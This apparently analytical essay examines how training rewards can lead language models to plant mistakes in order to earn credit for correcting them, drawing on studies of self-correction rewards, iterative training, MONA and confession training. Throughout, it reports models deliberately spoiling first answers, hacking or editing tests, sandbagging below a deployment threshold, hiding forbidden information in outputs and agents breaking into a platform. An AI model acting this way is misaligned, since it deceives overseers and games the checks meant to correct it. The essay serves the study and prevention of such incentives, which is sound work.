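Abbasloo and Cheng trained models to decide when to change their answers. The model answers a question, then argues against its own answer in a separate context where it can't see the correct answer. It then returns to the first conversation, judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is right, and gives a final answer.

They recognised that rewarding a repaired answer gives the model a reason to make the first one worse. "The exploit is real and has been observed in this codebase," they write. They give no measurements, such as how much worse first answers became or how long training took to produce the behaviour. Their statement is evidence that the problem can arise without anyone looking for it, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

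The reward they published gives a model much less incentive to answer wrongly at first than SCoRe's does when later rewards get full credit. A right first answer earns 1 and a right ruling earns 0.4. A right final answer usually earns 1, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for refusing a right objection.

Two right answers and a right ruling therefore earn 2.4. A deliberately wrong first answer also earns 2.4 if it is followed by a wrong objection, a right ruling and a right final answer, but only 1.4 if the objection is right. During training, the objection was right on 38% of the questions where the first answer was wrong. At that rate, deliberately answering wrong first would earn about 2.0 on average, even if the model always recovered. The published weights make this strategy unprofitable, but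 only narrowly. Raising the special reward from 2 to 3 would bring the average to about 2.6, above 2.4. Abbasloo and Cheng may have seen the exploit under different settings.

They treat first-answer accuracy as a check that the training has to pass. These are averages over nine sets of questions.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, first answer right | Gemma-2 9B, first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
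| Arguing against its own answer | 55.6% | 36.9% |
| Single answers only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 32.9% |

Training raised first-answer accuracy in every case, but that alone doesn't rule out spoiling, because a model could get better at answering and still ruin some first answers on purpose. The comparison with a model trained on single answers is more reassuring. That model had no reason to spoil its answer, since it had no second one to improve, yet its accuracy was no higher than first-answer accuracy after self-correction training.

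Other checks test for different shortcuts. A model could raise its score by copying the objection's answer, but models rewarded for the ruling copied it about 40% of the time, compared with 69% for a model rewarded only for its first answer. The model also receives no reward for the objection itself, because otherwise it might learn to write weak objections that were easy to reject.

Gemma-2 9B trained with SCoRe gave first answers that were about four points less accurate than those of the other trained Gemma models. About 5% of its first attempts during training had a format the grader couldn't read, compared with under 2% elsewhere. An unreadable first answer scores zero and is simple to fix, so giving one would be an easy way to earn the bonus. Abbasloo and Cheng used α = 10 and describe the rewards as coming turn by turn with "no discounting across turns". This could mean that each answer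 received only its own reward, or that the first also received full credit for the second. Under the second reading, the model would earn much more reward by spoiling its first answer.

Gemma's first answers may also have fallen behind for a more ordinary reason. Half of SCoRe's training kept them close to the original model's, which were only 27% accurate, so they had less chance to improve. Results also varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. But Qwen3-8B's first answers did not fall behind, even though half its training had the same constraint. The Gemma result could come from unstable training just as easily as from spoiling.

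### Paying less for each further attempt

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-SQL*, trained models to turn ordinary questions into database queries, with up to four attempts at each. After a failed attempt, a program compares the model's query with a reference answer and lists the parts that differ, such as a missing condition.

The reward for a correct query halves with each attempt, from 2 points on the first to 1 on the second, then 0.5 and 0.25. The model can also earn up to 1 point if its final query is closer to the reference than its first. Fixing a bad first query on the second attempt therefore earns at most 2 points from these two rewards, the same as getting it right the first time.

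However, the formula deducts 0.25 when the last query is no closer to the reference than the first. Read literally, this rule applies even to a query that was right the first time, which would then score 1.75. A model could do slightly better by starting with a query that ran but had almost nothing in common with the reference, and then fixing it. The fix would have to earn more than 0.75 for improvement, and few queries would leave that much room.

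Zhang and colleagues also removed the halving, so that a correct query earned 2 on any attempt. The total reward kept rising during training, but the model became much worse at answering in one attempt.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct on BIRD | Correct on Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 79.7% |
| Single attempts only | 61.2% | 84.8% |
| Several attempts, reward halves each time | 64.3% | 87.1% |
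| Several attempts, reward stays the same | 47.5% | 61.3% |

The models were tested on BIRD and Spider, two sets of database questions, with only one attempt at each question and no list of faults. With the halving, a model trained to correct its queries made better first attempts than one trained on single attempts. Without the halving, correction training left the model worse than it was at the start, though a developer watching only the total reward would have thought training was going well.

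According to the researchers, the model came to rely on feedback and no longer had much reason to get the first query right. Their reward formula also gave it a reason to get the first query wrong, because a correct first attempt earned 2, while a correct second attempt earned 2 plus the reward for improvement. After a failed query, the model also received a list of the query's faults, drawn from the reference answer, which made the next attempt easier.

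The halving, like the discount on later trades in prediction markets, works even if training gives the first attempt full credit for everything that follows.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, faced a similar problem in training models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Their models first practise single attempts, then learn to repair code using error messages and test results. In this second stage, the reward for a conversation stays anchored to the first attempt. They say this is meant to let models learn from repairs without encouraging them to exploit the repairs or making their first attempts worse.

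They also create extra repair exercises from tasks that every attempt in a group failed. One spoiled answer wouldn't be enough to produce such an exercise, because every other attempt in the group would also have to fail.

Models can also learn to give bad first answers by imitation, if their training examples include mistakes followed by corrections. Cheng and colleagues show the model the failed attempts in these examples but train it to reproduce only the final version. This seems a sensible precaution, though the danger may be small. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model without reinforcement learning on conversations in which a wrong answer was corrected, the share of its first answers that were correct rose from 52.6% to 55.4%.

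### Telling spoiling from neglect

A model's first answers can get worse during training simply because nothing rewards their quality. Training may also favor worse first answers if it rewards the improvement from the first answer to the second. Only the second cause fits the mislead-then-correct strategy. Tang and colleagues say their model wrote poor first answers "intentionally", but we can't tell from the scores whether it had a plan.

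The chart experiment separates the two causes better than the others. In the first two rows of its table, the first answer was not directly rewarded, and only the bonus differed. Without the bonus, first answers scored 81.8, so leaving them unrewarded had not ruined them. They still helped the model write its second answers, which were often copies of the first. The bonus accounts for the 15-point difference between the rows.

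The finished chart model shows a milder form of neglect. Its first answers scored 83.5, against 84.3 for a version trained only on single answers, and its first programs ran successfully 92.5% of the time, against 95.0%. The finished model's final training included no bonus for improvement, so it had little to gain from a bad first answer.

The database experiment doesn't distinguish between the possible causes, because removing the halving both reduced the incentive to get the first query right and increased the incentive to get it wrong. A run with neither the halving nor the reward for improvement would help separate them. If first queries still collapsed, neglect or reliance on the feedback would be enough to explain it.

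A developer can prevent neglect by putting some weight on the first answer. To prevent spoiling, the loss from a bad first answer has to be larger than the extra reward for fixing it. SCoRe already gave a reward of 1 for a right first answer, but this would not have outweighed the bonus of 10 if the first answer had received full credit for later rewards.

An overseer who can't see the training rewards could look for a large improvement between answers without much improvement in the final result. A model that had really become better at correcting mistakes should also produce better final results. In the chart experiment, the bonus raised the share of charts that improved from 3.4% to 87.5%, but raised the final score by only 0.4 points.

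The overseer could also apply the test suggested by the Coscia case by giving the model the same questions and telling it that only its first answer will count. If accuracy recovers, the model had the ability and wasn't using it. If accuracy stays low, the result is less clear, because a model that always had a second chance in training may write poor first answers out of habit. A short period of training on first answers alone might then help show whether the model lacks the ability, since it should recover an unused skill faster than it would learn a missing one.

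All five projects trained models on tasks where a program could check the answer, and none studied a chatbot in public use. A chatbot's judge may have no answer key, so a model may benefit from different mistakes. A subtle error might get full marks the first time, leaving nothing to gain from correcting it. The model would gain most from an error the judge was sure to notice once the model pointed it out, such as a wrong date or a missing step. Setting γ to 0 within each conversation would remove the direct reward for such an error, but it wouldn't address effects across separate conversations.

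## Whether the incentive can reach across conversations and training rounds

The 2026 post *AI mistake seeding* suggests that a model could benefit from a planted mistake beyond a single conversation if developers use its conversations as prompts for the next round of training. The post offers no data and calls the idea "just a hypothesis and not proof of anything", but researchers have separately examined several claims on which the idea depends.

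### Whether judges prefer a correction

The post assumes a judge may score a corrected mistake above an answer that was right the first time, especially if the judge's instructions stress honesty and transparency. A direct test would show a judge the same final answer twice, once alone and once with the faulty draft it replaced. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses a design like this to look for bias in AI judges.

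*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also provides some indirect evidence. It found that phrases such as "wait, let me think" significantly influenced the verdicts of AI judges that reason before they answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes this bias as a tendency to favour whichever answer comes after the phrase. In its example, the answer before the phrase correctly says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the answer after it says the opposite. A judge with this bias favours apparent second thoughts, but it wouldn't necessarily score a chatbot's correction above an answer that was right the first time.

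### When earlier replies get credit

The post's main objection to its own idea is that training usually rewards only the latest reply. This objection holds for some training methods but not others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares two methods. In single-turn training, the model writes one reply to a conversation from a dataset, so it has no earlier reply of its own to make worse. In multi-turn training, the model continues its own conversations, and its reward is the average score of its replies.

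Suppose a judge gives 7 points for a fresh right answer, 5 for a mistake and 10 for a correction. Two right answers average 7, while a mistake followed by a correction averages 7.5. Planting a mistake raises the average score if the correction gains more, compared with a fresh right answer, than the mistake loses. The penalty for a mistake may be even smaller for AI agents that carry out long tasks. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes training in which the agent receives a single reward when the task ends, so an early mistake lowers the reward only if it affects the result.

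*PAG* (2025) shows what can happen when later rewards reach an earlier step. It describes a model trained to solve a mathematics problem, check its own answer, and try again only if the check finds a mistake. When the researchers let rewards from the second attempt count towards the check, the model began to say "The answer is wrong" about every answer, including the right ones, because a false verdict gave it another chance at reward. Crediting each step only with its own reward prevented this.

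### Two rounds of training on the model's own replies

The post answers the objection with a training loop that doesn't need credit to pass backwards. A judge scores a batch of replies and discards the worst, and developers train the model on the rest. The model then writes the conversations that serve as prompts for the next round. If some of its replies contain easy mistakes, the next round will offer more mistakes to correct.

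Suppose a model has two habits, each producing half its replies. When it follows the honest habit, it answers correctly. When it follows the seeding habit, it puts a small mistake in each reply but corrects any mistake it finds earlier in the conversation. In the first round, the earlier messages contain no mistakes, and the judge keeps 80% of honest replies and 60% of seeding ones. Seeding replies then make up 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or 43%, of the training data.

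If the model learns to reproduce these proportions, 43% of the conversations in the second round will contain a planted mistake. The outcome then depends on how effective the honest habit is against these mistakes.

| Second round | Honest replies kept after a planted mistake | Seeding replies kept after a planted mistake | Seeding share after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both habits correct mistakes | 100% | 80% | 37% |
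| The honest habit often lets them pass | 40% | 90% | 47% |

In the first row, the seeding habit creates opportunities that benefit both habits equally. It still loses replies because of the new mistakes it makes, so it keeps declining no matter how many mistakes are in the prompts. In the second row, the seeding habit gains more from the planted mistakes than it loses elsewhere, and one more round would take it past half.

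With the numbers in the second row, the seeding habit has an advantage of 50 percentage points in conversations that contain a mistake and a disadvantage of 20 points in the rest. If f is the share of conversations with a mistake, the habit grows only when

50f > 20(1 − f),

which means that f must be above about 29%. A rare habit would therefore die out. If seeding started at 10% of replies, the first round would reduce it to under 8%, and it would continue to fall.

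Both habits belong to the same model and can draw on the same knowledge, so it isn't obvious why one should be better at correcting mistakes than the other. The post's explanation is that the seeding habit corrects mistakes by reflex, whether or not this helps. An honest reply might ignore a harmless typo and answer the user's question. In that case, the seeding habit would have an advantage only if the judge gave too much credit for trivial corrections.

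### A habit that comes along with another

Seeding could also spread if replies that correct mistakes are more likely to contain new ones. Suppose 40% of replies with a correction also contain a new mistake, compared with 20% of other replies. If training raises the share of replies with a correction from half to three quarters, the share with a new mistake rises from 30% to 35%, unless the judge penalises new mistakes enough to offset this.

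Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes such side effects. For a trait that anyone can measure from the replies alone, the change in its average level after a training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how much of the trait a reply shows, and ω is the reply's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive when training raises the probability of replies with the trait relative to replies without it, even if the reward does not explicitly include the trait.

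One experiment used a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost all of them, including the wrong ones in the final test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end.

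This shows that an unwanted habit can become almost universal without being directly rewarded. But following suggestions that are often right is a good way to answer questions the model can't solve, while planting a mistake usually lowers the score of the reply that contains it. Planting mistakes would therefore have to be linked to good corrections strongly enough to outweigh the lower score.

### Whether habits grow when models copy themselves

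In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. They gave the first model a trait, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or a low opinion of humanity, and measured the trait on a 100-point scale over repeated rounds. They counted it as growing if, in the fourth round or later, it was at least 15 points higher than in the first model.

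Usually the trait stayed about the same or faded. In 270 trials in which models learned from documents written by their predecessors, it grew in only 12. Even when the trait grew, a small change in the setup could reverse the result. In one experiment with chat replies, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it, but almost disappeared by the sixth round when they used 26.

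Training models to prefer their predecessor's replies to those of the original model gave a different result. Traits then grew reliably if each round continued from the previous model, but mostly stopped growing if each round restarted from the original.

The simple copying experiments had no judge to keep some replies and discard others, so they don't test the selection that the post relies on. The preference experiments are closer, because selection favoured the trait in every round. But the researchers built in that preference, whereas in the post's scenario a judge would have to favour planting mistakes because of the corrections they make possible. None of the traits was a habit of making mistakes in order to fix them.

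### Choosing between trained models

A developer can also create a longer-term incentive by training many models and keeping the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
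| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating costs 0.5 immediately and adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agents should have ignored the next reward and defected. With ordinary training, they almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, compares them at regular intervals, and replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Large populations with frequent comparisons often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's training still used a γ of 0. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the outer loop compares scores.

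A second experiment is closer to planting an error. A program had to predict two numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increased its error on that number but made the other easier to predict next time. The outer loop again often led the program to predict more than 0.5.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. A standard method called Q-learning, also with a γ of 0, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers chose particular starting conditions. It estimated each move's value from past rewards. Because the agent tended to repeat its moves, the benefit of earlier cooperation made cooperating now look better than it was.

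Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the problem in these small tests by moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its investment. The same remedy didn't work in their simulation of a news recommendation service, where the outer loop made users' interests change faster and further.

Training a single language model on its own conversations already partly resembles that remedy. The honest habit and the seeding habit are trained on the same pool of prompts, so the honest habit can also be rewarded for correcting mistakes the seeding habit plants. This is why the seeding habit fails in the first row of the two-round example. According to the post, AI companies don't train large language models with evolutionary methods because they are too expensive, but it suggests that developers' repeated choices about which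 models and methods to keep could have a similar effect.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

None of these routes requires a model to know that it is in training. The post also describes a hypothetical model that does know this and plants simple mistakes so that later versions can earn rewards by fixing them without changing in other ways. Such a model would need to act on its beliefs about what earns rewards.

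*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested whether reinforcement learning makes this more likely. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.

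The models then had to promise a supervisor that they would not use a certain editing tool, even though it would help them complete a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% case. Its behaviour changed mainly when it came to believe the grader wanted honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, the difference was also much larger late in training.

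The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more, but the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks. Models that had learned to cheat on tests were more responsive to these preferences. For one choice of style, learning to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

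These results make it more plausible that a model would plant mistakes if it believed that graders preferred corrections. But breaking a promise helps the model complete its current task, so the study doesn't show that a model would give up reward now to let a later version earn more. Researchers could test this with the same method by teaching one copy that graders prefer corrections and another that they prefer answers that are right the first time, then comparing how many mistakes each makes in its first replies.

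### Replacing future rewards with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for setting up later rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of counting discounted later rewards, MONA credits an action only with

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Market making has a similar per-step myopia but no separate payment for future value.

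They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests checked whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.
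- **Reviewing loans.** A model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. The researchers made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, while the applicant's finances were right only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
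- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a simple grid had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ended the task. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box and collect a reward for both. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The test-writing environment most resembles planting a mistake, because the model does poor work in the first step to earn more reward in the second. MONA removed the benefit of doing this without anyone having to recognise the trick.

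MONA may also prevent good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in those systems.

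Approval can also bring back the incentive it is supposed to remove. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the summary, even though it was optimising only one step at a time.

An overseer who tried to predict future rewards could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, rewarding only improvements gives 0.4 for honesty and 0.7 after a planted error. An overseer who accurately predicted the later reward would give the error an approval of 0.7, so even a myopic agent would do better by planting it. The overseer needs to judge whether the message helps the person receiving it, not how much reward the agent will get from the consequences.

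Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence rewards after the current step, but still has one to influence the approval it receives now. It could gain by making a bad answer look good, and MONA needs to be combined with other methods to prevent this ordinary kind of deception.

MONA would not necessarily stop mistakes from spreading between training rounds either. In the two-round example, the judge already scores every reply separately, so there is no later reward for MONA to remove. The seeding habit grows in the second row because the model's earlier replies have changed the prompts. Developers could prevent this by using prompts from another source, or by removing mistakes from the model's conversations before reusing them. To test whether the problem occurs, they could train one copy of a model on its own conversations and another on a fixed set,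 then compare how many mistakes each makes when no earlier message needs correcting.

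## Rewards for admitting or reporting faults

The engineering company Siemens hired David Tinley in 2002 as a contractor in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, where he wrote automated spreadsheets, according to The Hacker News (2019). From about 2014 until May 2016, he hid "logic bombs" in his programs, code that made them fail after a set date. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Intentionally Damaged Computers by Planting Logic Bombs into Programs* (2019) says that Siemens didn't know the cause and needed Tinley to fix the failures. The programs failed about every three months, Signorini reported for the news site TribLive.

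The scheme came to light in May 2016, when Tinley was out of town and somebody else had to make a repair. He gave Siemens staff the password that unlocked the spreadsheets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Siemens Contractor Jailed for Planting Logic Bombs*. In July 2019 he pleaded guilty to intentionally damaging a protected computer, which carries up to ten years in prison. That December a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, two years of supervised release and a $7,500 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). Tinley also paid $42,000 for a review of Siemens's systems. His lawyer said the code was there to display messages when employees used the programs incorrectly.

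Siemens called Tinley in for each repair, and the password kept anyone else from making the repair or looking inside. A warranty would have removed the profit without proof of intent, because Siemens could have refused to pay him for repairing faults in his own work. But a contractor who earns nothing for such repairs has little reason to mention a fault that nobody has noticed. AI developers have the same difficulty when they want a model to admit its own failures.

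### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward a model for admitting faults. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, or confession, after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, says whether the answer followed each, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A separate model scores the report for honesty. That score affects only the training of the report, so an admission can't lower or raise the reward for the main answer.

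According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers added this step to ordinary reinforcement learning 25% of the time. The grader had no answer key for whether the model had followed its instructions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty should still get the highest reward, because telling the truth is easier than inventing a lie that will hold up when checked.

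In the paper's example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader into accepting a bad solution, so trying to trick the grader earns more on average. Lying about the trick in its confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead admit the trick and show exactly how it works. If that convinces the grader more than half the time, the model does best by cheating and then admitting it.

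Confessions therefore leave the reward for cheating unchanged. Barak and colleagues compare confessions to a tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds. Developers benefit because they find out about the cheating and can fix the task or the grader.

In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke the rules in 20% of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess more than a fifth of its violations. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives a more direct figure for some of the hacking tests, in which the model admitted nearly 90% of violations.

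The researchers also trained the model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. One task asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader accepted these sentences increasingly often. The same grader scored the confessions, but there it could check miscounts that the model pointed out instead of having to find them itself. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

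### When an admission earns more than a clean report

A model that behaved well has nothing to admit, so its incentives depend on the reward for accurately reporting "no violation". Suppose a good answer gets a reward of 1, a deliberately faulty one gets 0.8 because the grader notices part of the problem, and a report gets 1 if the grader accepts it.

| How the grader treats accurate reports | Good answer, clean report | Faulty answer, admission | Gain from the fault |
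|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the same for both | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Pays only for admissions | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Accepts 70% of clean reports and 95% of admissions | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 0.8 + 0.95 = 1.75 | 0.05 |

With equal pay, a model gains nothing by misbehaving in order to confess. If only admissions earn a reward, it gains a lot. In general, let a be the chance that the grader accepts an accurate admission, n the chance that it accepts an accurate clean report, C the reward for an accepted report, and D what the fault costs in the main score. Planting the fault pays when

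C(a − n) > D.

This applies only if the reward for the report also counts towards the answer before it. OpenAI rewards the two separately, so even in the second row the model would get no direct reward for planting a fault. Bonuses for improved second answers are likewise safer when the first answer gets no credit for them. The separation protects less if a developer later chooses between trained models by their total scores, or if a model acts on its own beliefs about what graders like.

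The third row is the hardest to rule out, because its grader is meant to reward both reports equally. But an admission is easier to confirm than a clean report, which is the advantage Barak and colleagues describe. A grader can confirm an admission by checking one specific claim, while confirming that nothing went wrong requires looking for every possible problem in the answer. A cautious grader might therefore reject accurate clean reports more often than accurate admissions.

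OpenAI's results show little sign of this so far. In the word-count test, confessions stayed highly accurate when the model had followed its instructions. But the grader tended to prefer longer confessions, and false admissions rose slightly in some of the other tests. A preference for longer confessions would favour answers that give the model more to admit, though neither effect shows that the model planted faults.

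Some models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Each figure comes from only 40 questions, but the results suggest that a developer who counts admissions may count some faults that don't exist.

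A model loses less by inventing a fault than by planting one, because its main answer can remain good. A grader can prevent this by demanding evidence that the fault is real. But if the grader still rewards admissions more than clean reports, the model can earn the extra reward only by having a real fault to admit.

### Drawing out faults that are hard to explain

A grader may also reject an admission it doesn't understand. A commenter on the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues imagines a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. In this example, the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering by itself and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation, so the model would do better to admit a few minor problems and leave out the tampering. The commenter suggests giving the model a large bonus based on the worst thing it accurately confesses.

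Suppose again that an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns nothing. Hiding the tampering earns 0.999 on average, while revealing it earns 0.95. A bonus of about 0.05 for revealing it would make honesty the better choice, and an admission would then earn almost exactly what an accurate clean report does.

Some faults are harder to explain than others. If the grader had only a 20% chance of understanding the tampering, the bonus would have to be about 4. An equally serious fault that the grader understood 95% of the time would need a much smaller bonus, but with the same one it would earn 4.75, compared with 1 for an accurate clean report. If that reward applied to the main answer, the model could gain by planting a serious fault that was easy to explain.

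In their replies, Barak and colleagues favour a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or difficult judgement. This has a clear advantage over the bonus, because a model can avoid the penalty by behaving well. But it depends on the grader detecting omissions. If an honest report had a 20% chance of being understood and an omission had a 0.1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be about 800 times the reward for an accepted report. If the grader caught 10% of omissions, 7 times the reward would be enough. The researchers are also exploring ways to give the grader more computing time than the model it checks, which could help it catch more omissions.

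Another commenter proposes training on tasks where developers already know how a model could cheat, so that they can reward it for reporting even subtle cheating. Including tasks they know to be clean would help them catch false reports of cheating. They could also measure how often the grader wrongly rejects accurate reports of cheating and accurate reports of no cheating, then adjust the rewards until both earn the same on average. The model might still behave differently on unfamiliar tasks, especially if it recognised which ones were tests.

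### Whether the training made the model more honest

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without this training. Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after a newer training run and found little change when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often reported that it had broken an instruction, whereas before it might have reported only that it was unsure.

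That is a useful improvement, but it could come from greater thoroughness rather than greater honesty. The researchers looked at the mistaken confessions from both the trained and untrained models and found no deliberate omissions. A test of honesty needs a situation in which the untrained model conceals what it has done, and these evaluations may not have included one.

A small reproduction with the open model Qwen3-8B also suggests that thoroughness affects how accurate the reports are. On the word-count task, most false reports by untrained models disappeared when the prompt made them number every word before confessing. The task asked for a word count after each sentence, so some of the wrong counts may have been honest mistakes. The trained model kept reporting honestly when a prompt warned that failures would count against it. But when a prompt told it to claim full compliance regardless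 of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

The most relevant result for planted faults comes from a sandbagging test in which training seemed to make confessions worse. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues agree that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. A model that planted an error could truthfully confess that its answer was wrong, and the overseer would still not know whether the error was an accident.

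### Reporting a broken test instead of exploiting it

Models can also report faults that they didn't cause. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether models would be less likely to cheat on broken programming tests if they had a way to report them. She used nine problems whose automatic checkers rejected some valid solutions or contained bad data. Eight models from five families attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs in each.

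In some runs, the model could use a tool to report a defect to an independent authority. In others, it received a policy that prohibited editing the tests or writing in the expected answers by hand. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the model did either, even when its solution was correct.

| Condition | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool available |
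| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | No tool available |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely. All the remaining hacks came from two Gemini models, one of which hacked more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. Success rates hardly changed (50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both), so the models weren't simply giving up. A one-sentence warning in the prompt reduced hacking only to 16.9%.

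The reports were also accurate. Of 154, 153 named the real defect, and 152 came from runs without any hacking. Gomez takes this as evidence that the tool redirects models from exploiting defects to reporting them. That probably explains only some of the reports. Adding the tool to the policy prevented about 16 hacks, but models filed 95 reports in that condition, so most of them probably came from runs that would not have involved hacking anyway. Across the two conditions with the tool, the reports still raised the share of runs in which the overseer learned of the defect to 48.3%, from 38.2% with monitoring of the models' reasoning and code comments alone.

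The tool's own effect is harder to judge because its instructions also told models that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests". Nine problems from one set are also a narrow basis for predicting what models will do elsewhere.

More importantly for the mislead-then-correct strategy, nobody trained these models to report faults or rewarded them for doing so. The defects were there before the models arrived, and the models gained nothing from a false report. Gomez notes that false reports may bring a benefit when several agents compete, and cites experiments in which misaligned agents filed them to eliminate their rivals.

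OpenAI has since begun to add the missing reward. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from a group of 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

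Rewarding agents for reporting defects gives them an acceptable way out of an impossible task, but it could also give them a reason to break a difficult one. Suppose solving a task earns 1 and reporting a real defect earns 0.5. An agent with less than a 50% chance of solving the task would earn more by damaging the test and reporting the damage, if the grader looked only at the damaged copy. Models can already tamper with tests. In Gomez's runs with neither measure, 35 of the 85 hacks involved editing the test files. The grader could remove the incentive by checking every report against an untouched copy of the task and rewarding only reports of defects that were there at the start.

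### Bounties and the authorship rule

Software companies have a similar problem when they pay outsiders to find security faults. Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox, paid $965,750 for 348 bugs between 2017 and 2019, according to Mozilla (2020). That is an average of about $2,775 each, so someone who could secretly add bugs to Firefox and then report them might make a good living.

Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* deals with this by refusing to pay anyone who wrote the faulty code or was "otherwise involved" in contributing it. Employees and contractors can't claim at all, which would have excluded someone in Tinley's position. Mozilla doesn't need to prove that an author meant to create the fault, and authors can still report their mistakes without payment.

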